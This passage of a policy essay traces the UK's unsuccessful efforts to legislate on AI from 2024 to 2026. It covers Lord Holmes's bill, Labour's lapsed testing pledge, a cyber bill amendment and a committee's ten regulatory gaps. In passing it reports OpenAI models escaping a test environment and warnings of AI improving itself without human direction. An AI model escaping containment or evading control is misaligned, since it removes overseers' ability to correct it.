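Replying for the government, Camrose said that laws passed too soon could prove ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. The risk of going out of date is a weak objection to a bill that left nearly all its detail to ministers and let them amend much of the rest. The Delegated Powers Committee had in fact complained that the bill left too much to ministers. The objection about ineffectiveness is fairer for frontier AI, but Camrose could not press it because he was not proposing any binding duty on developers himself.

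The minister's strongest objection was to AI officers. He said that it was too soon to require them even for the most capable systems, and that for most uses of AI the burden could become disproportionate to the risk. Clause 4 applied to "any business" that used AI, which would include a plumber who writes invoices with ChatGPT. Holmes had already said that the role need not be one person's whole job, and that the principle of proportionality ran through the bill. But the bill applied that principle to the Authority, while ministers would write the regulations. Ministers could have lightened the officer's duties, but the clause gave them no clear power to exempt small firms.

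On labelling, Camrose said that no technology for identifying AI-generated material had yet proved workable at scale. That is a good reason not to require an invisible watermark in every image, but Clause 5 would require suppliers to tell customers that a product or service involves AI. A recruitment firm, for example, could do this with a notice on its website and would need no new technology. On copyright, Camrose promised only that an update would come soon.

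### One regulator or many

Camrose also rejected the AI Authority, preferring a "central function" inside DSIT that would monitor risks and coordinate regulators without a statutory basis. He and Holmes were closer than they sounded. Holmes said that his Authority would in many ways not be much bigger in scope than the unit DSIT was planning, and Camrose accepted that the function might one day move out of central government. They disagreed over whether the body should be set up by law, which would stop ministers from quietly dropping it.

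Several peers quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands", and Holmes repeated it in his closing speech. The phrase also fits much of his own proposal. His Authority would have watched, reviewed, coordinated and educated, but the bill gave it few means of making anyone act. Ranger's fear of an overambitious regulator was justified by the Authority's very long list of tasks, but not by its limited powers.

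The case for existing regulators is that they know their fields, so a medicines regulator is better placed than a general AI body to judge software that reads scans. Their expertise does not help people in fields without a competent regulator. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, said he had searched the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, but could not find one. He thought the gap analysis in clause 1 should be kept even if the rest of the bill was not.

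The same problem came up in June 2026, when Holmes secured a short debate on whether Britain needed a cross-sector AI bill. A peer asked the Labour minister what happens where there is no competent regulator. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* reports her reply that consistency has to be balanced against context and that each regulator is well placed to apply its own duties, but does not explain who would act where no regulator exists. Lord Harper, a Conservative, suggested a short law that would make existing regulators adopt common principles, without creating a new regulator. This was close to the white paper's original plan and would have been simpler than Holmes's bill.

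Expertise matters as much as legal structure. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, argued in 2024 that people who understand AI are scarce and that overstretched regulators would produce weak results. This argument supports a single specialist body most strongly for frontier models, because they belong to no one sector and AISI already had staff to examine them. In the 2026 debate, one peer described a proposed bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test models before release, among other functions. That bill was much closer to a frontier AI law than Holmes's, but it had not been selected in the ballot for private members' bills.

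### The bill's fate

No peer tabled an amendment, so the Lords skipped the committee stage on 24 April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). This saved time but meant that nobody fixed clause 5 or narrowed clause 4.

The Lords passed the bill on 10 May and sent it to the Commons. Holmes called it illogical to have followed the Bletchley summit with only a voluntary code. Lord Leong, for Labour, wished the bill well and promised that his party would "urgently introduce binding regulation" of its own. Camrose repeated that the government did not support the bill. He wanted to wait for legislation that addressed specific risks, "rather than blanket legislation that goes to all of them", according to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024). "Blanket" was a fair description of Holmes's bill. Sunak called a general election on 22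 May, and the bill fell when Parliament was dissolved.

Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, under the Labour government. Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?* says the text was the same as in 2023, so it still did not require testing of frontier models. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists a first reading that day, a formality without debate, and no later stage.

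A year later Holmes criticised Labour's own inaction. The government had said in its first King's Speech, in July 2024, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. "Some 20 months later - no bill, no consultation and very little comment," he wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. He called "wait and see" the perspective of "the spectator, not the player". He said the government had admitted that it needed primary legislation on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab (a planned scheme for supervised trials), but was offering neither a general law nor specific ones.

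The complaint about delay was justified, but Holmes overstated what ministers had admitted. His one-page paper published that February, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (Holmes, 2026), had said only that ministers indicated such laws "may be required". The four specific needs also support four specific laws as much as one general law. The paper directed readers to the 2023 bill, which would have done little about the first need on the list.

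The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 opened a new session, again without an AI bill, as SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) noted. Private members' bills do not carry over between sessions, so Holmes's second attempt had lapsed, and there is no sign of a third. In July he again asked the government whether an AI bill would bring clarity and consistency. According to Hansard, the minister answered that the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to".

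## Labour's pledge of binding rules, and what became of it

Labour fought the 2024 election promising the binding rules that Sunak had put off. That February Peter Kyle, its shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code. AI companies would have to give the government their test data and say what they were testing for. If they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability, they would also have to tell ministers and test its safety under independent oversight. Kyle argued that Parliament had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

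In June Kyle promised to put the companies' existing commitments into law. Labour's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

### A bill for a handful of companies

After Labour won in July 2024, ministers planned a short bill that would have required developers of large language models to submit them to AISI for testing. Kyle, by then Secretary of State, said in November that the voluntary agreements were working but that the bill would make them legally binding. The bill would also have moved AISI out of his department and put it at arm's length from ministers.

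Such a bill would have avoided most of Camrose's objections to Lord Holmes's bill, because it would have placed no duties on ordinary businesses. But a duty to submit a model for testing does not by itself give anyone the power to stop its release, and because ministers never published a draft, they never settled in public what would happen after a bad test result.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is far broader. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for systems used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit and policing. It also has rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to the most powerful models, whose developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Only these rules overlap with Labour's plan. Labour's bill would have created no duties for a recruitment firm that buys a shortlisting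 tool, for example, whereas the EU law provides for them. The EU also relies on developers to do the main testing, while Labour wanted models to go to a state laboratory.

### Two years of postponement

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills included no AI bill, and ministers had not yet consulted on one.

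Ministers had hoped to publish the bill by Christmas. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it until at least the summer, because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle instead wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, which would also settle whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. Peers had been holding up a data bill over that question, and ministers needed to address it in another bill.

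This tied compulsory testing, the simplest part of Labour's programme, to copyright, the most contentious. A testing duty would have affected a few companies that had already agreed to testing in principle, whereas a copyright law had to divide money and control between the AI industry and musicians, writers and publishers. The two sides were far from a settlement. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained neither the narrow bill nor the wider one that included copyright. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that ministers under Keir Starmer had also planned to make testing compulsory, but that the plan had lapsed.

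Sunak's government had said that too little was known to write a law. Labour's ministers had promised a law within months and never adopted that argument. They held back because of worries about Washington and investment, which more evidence from AISI could do little to resolve.

### The Burnham government and the cyber bill

By late July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer and decided to disband DSIT. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported that peers used an urgent question to press the new administration to explain its strategy for AI and science. In September peers went further and called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in early October ministers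 were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and told companies not to release a system they could not adequately control. But his written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), contained no plan for a frontier AI bill. Narayan proposed instead to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords.

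That bill mainly covers hospitals, power and water companies, and the firms that run their computers. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it brings data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises fines. Narayan wanted it to cover AI risks too, including loss of control. He was also considering how organisations could report near misses.

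The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for UnHerd, interprets the new clause much more broadly. In Smith's reading, ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests themselves, and penalise companies that refused.

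The clause would apply to these companies through their customers. Smith explained that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The same could happen if the customer had built its own system on an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download.

If Smith's reading is right, this is the nearest any British government has come to binding requirements on frontier developers. The route is odd, though, because the law would cover a developer when an essential service depended on its model, regardless of how capable or dangerous the model was. An ordinary model that schedules repairs for a water company could qualify, while a far more powerful unreleased model would not, because it would have no British customers. Kyle had planned to test models before their release.

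Smith also objected to the haste. The government had introduced the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and 26 October was likely to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. The complaint is fair, because ministers had gone more than two years without publishing a frontier AI bill and then gave Parliament a week to consider powers over developers abroad.

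The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" it and would table a further amendment. Ministers would then have to consult industry and make secondary legislation (detailed rules issued under an Act) before the AI provisions took full effect, so developers had no new duties under them at the start of December.

Another set of amendments, published in August, would let ministers order organisations in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable products already installed. Martin (2026) noted in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the government adapted these powers from those it had used against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly. Ministers could presumably use the powers to remove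 an AI product from a hospital, but they would not learn anything about the model by doing so, or stop its sale to other buyers.

### The ten gaps

On 18 November a cross-party committee of MPs set out how much a fuller law would have to cover. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) begins from the fact that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee, whose chair is the Labour MP Liam Byrne, praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor the disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps:

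1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. It has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. There is no independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and developers' own use of unreleased models are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
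7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The law on liability and redress is inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Irreversible release is mainly a problem with open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies people have downloaded. The committee noted that Chinese companies were producing more and more of these models.

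Labour's original bill would have created a power to obtain models and might have produced some of the evidence needed before release. It would have left most of the other gaps open, as ministers described it. The October clause could help with access and incidents, but only where a developer supplies an essential service. Neither measure was designed to address what happens inside a company before it releases a model, which is when OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped from a test environment.

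The committee thought no single law would be enough, and suggested combining targeted rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting answer to Sunak, because Parliament would not need to know which safeguards work. Developers would have to find out, and could be liable if they failed. But a court could hardly enforce the duty until someone had decided which harms and risks were unacceptable, and the lack of such a decision is the first gap on the committee's list.

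The report also makes an economic case. The committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The argument is plausible, and recent incidents had given people reasons for distrust, but the OECD's estimates do not show how much of the potential gain depends on a safety law.

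### Burnham's four guardrails

Twelve days later, Burnham warned senior MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He had asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, and had that weekend questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their research.

His main proposal was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good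 purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The government had also put another £500 million in the Budget towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, but did not propose to make them accept it.

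Two of the guardrails, on incident reporting and independent checks, closely match gaps in British law that Byrne's committee had asked the government to close. Even with an international agreement, governments would normally still have to legislate at home to compel companies to report incidents, unless the agreement is to be another set of voluntary commitments. There is still a good reason to want the agreement first, because a company cannot avoid the rules by withdrawing from one country if all the large economies adopt them.

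### Reynolds and the loss of access

When the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law on 6 December, the main reason he gave the BBC was that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive, and said no single country could pass such a law. A few days earlier, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

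Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He was right, but the committee had not claimed otherwise. It had acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, which was partly why it wanted a convention as well as a law. A British statute could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in America, but the British government could still use one to find out what the company was selling to British hospitals.

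The argument about access deserves more attention, because companies do sometimes hold models back from countries whose laws concern them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation.

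Smith cited the two percentages as evidence that regulatory friction was already limiting Britain's access. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. Meta accounted for an unusually large share of the delayed and withheld releases. It held back about 26% of its own in the EU and 15% in Britain. But Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked as the most capable at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model from the start. Delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market.

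Even so, the study does not settle whether the AI Act will drive models out of Europe. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, three months after the data end. A company that tolerated the rules before then might behave differently afterwards. The first months of enforcement are the best available test of Reynolds's prediction, and the GovAI figures do not cover them. The figures do show that the existence of binding rules, with a known date for enforcement, was not enough to drive the leading models out of Europe.

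The same report describes a loss of access with a different cause: American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. The researchers suggested that American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise describes increasingly common restrictions on access to models on security grounds. Britain can therefore lose access without passing any law. This makes its dependence on America more serious, but it weakens the argument that holding back from legislation protects its access.

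### Terms of sale

According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's law works this way: it applies to models placed on the European market wherever their developers are based, so the EU does not need jurisdiction over a laboratory in California. A company that dislikes the terms can stay out of the market, but it loses the customers there.

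The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company might accept an expensive condition from Brussels and refuse the same one from London. How likely it is to leave Britain therefore depends on what the law demands. It would have little reason to leave a rich market over a short testing period at AISI, which the largest developers have often accepted voluntarily. An open-ended power to block a release, or liability for any harm a model causes, would give it much more reason to go. Reynolds's objection is weakest against the narrow bill that Labour had promised, and is stronger against a law that addresses more of the committee's ten gaps.

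Byrne's approach relies on terms of sale, so it also would not cover models that a company chooses not to sell. AISI's most important work in 2026 was on Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public, and no British law on sales would have obliged Anthropic to share it. The Guardian reported that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. For unreleased models, this fear is reasonable.

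But the access that officials wanted to protect was not secure under the voluntary system either. In his October statement, Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. The negotiations succeeded, and he confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models.

Reynolds's position is hardest to reconcile with the government's own cyber bill. In October ministers asked Parliament for a clause that, on Smith's reading, would let them inspect foreign developers, require tests and punish refusal. If a legal duty to test would drive companies away, this power might lead them to stop supplying British power stations and hospitals, which most need the tools to find flaws in their own systems. Ministers could answer that a reserve power over critical suppliers is less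 burdensome than a duty covering every frontier model. That would be a reason to draft a testing law carefully rather than to rule one out, as Reynolds had done.
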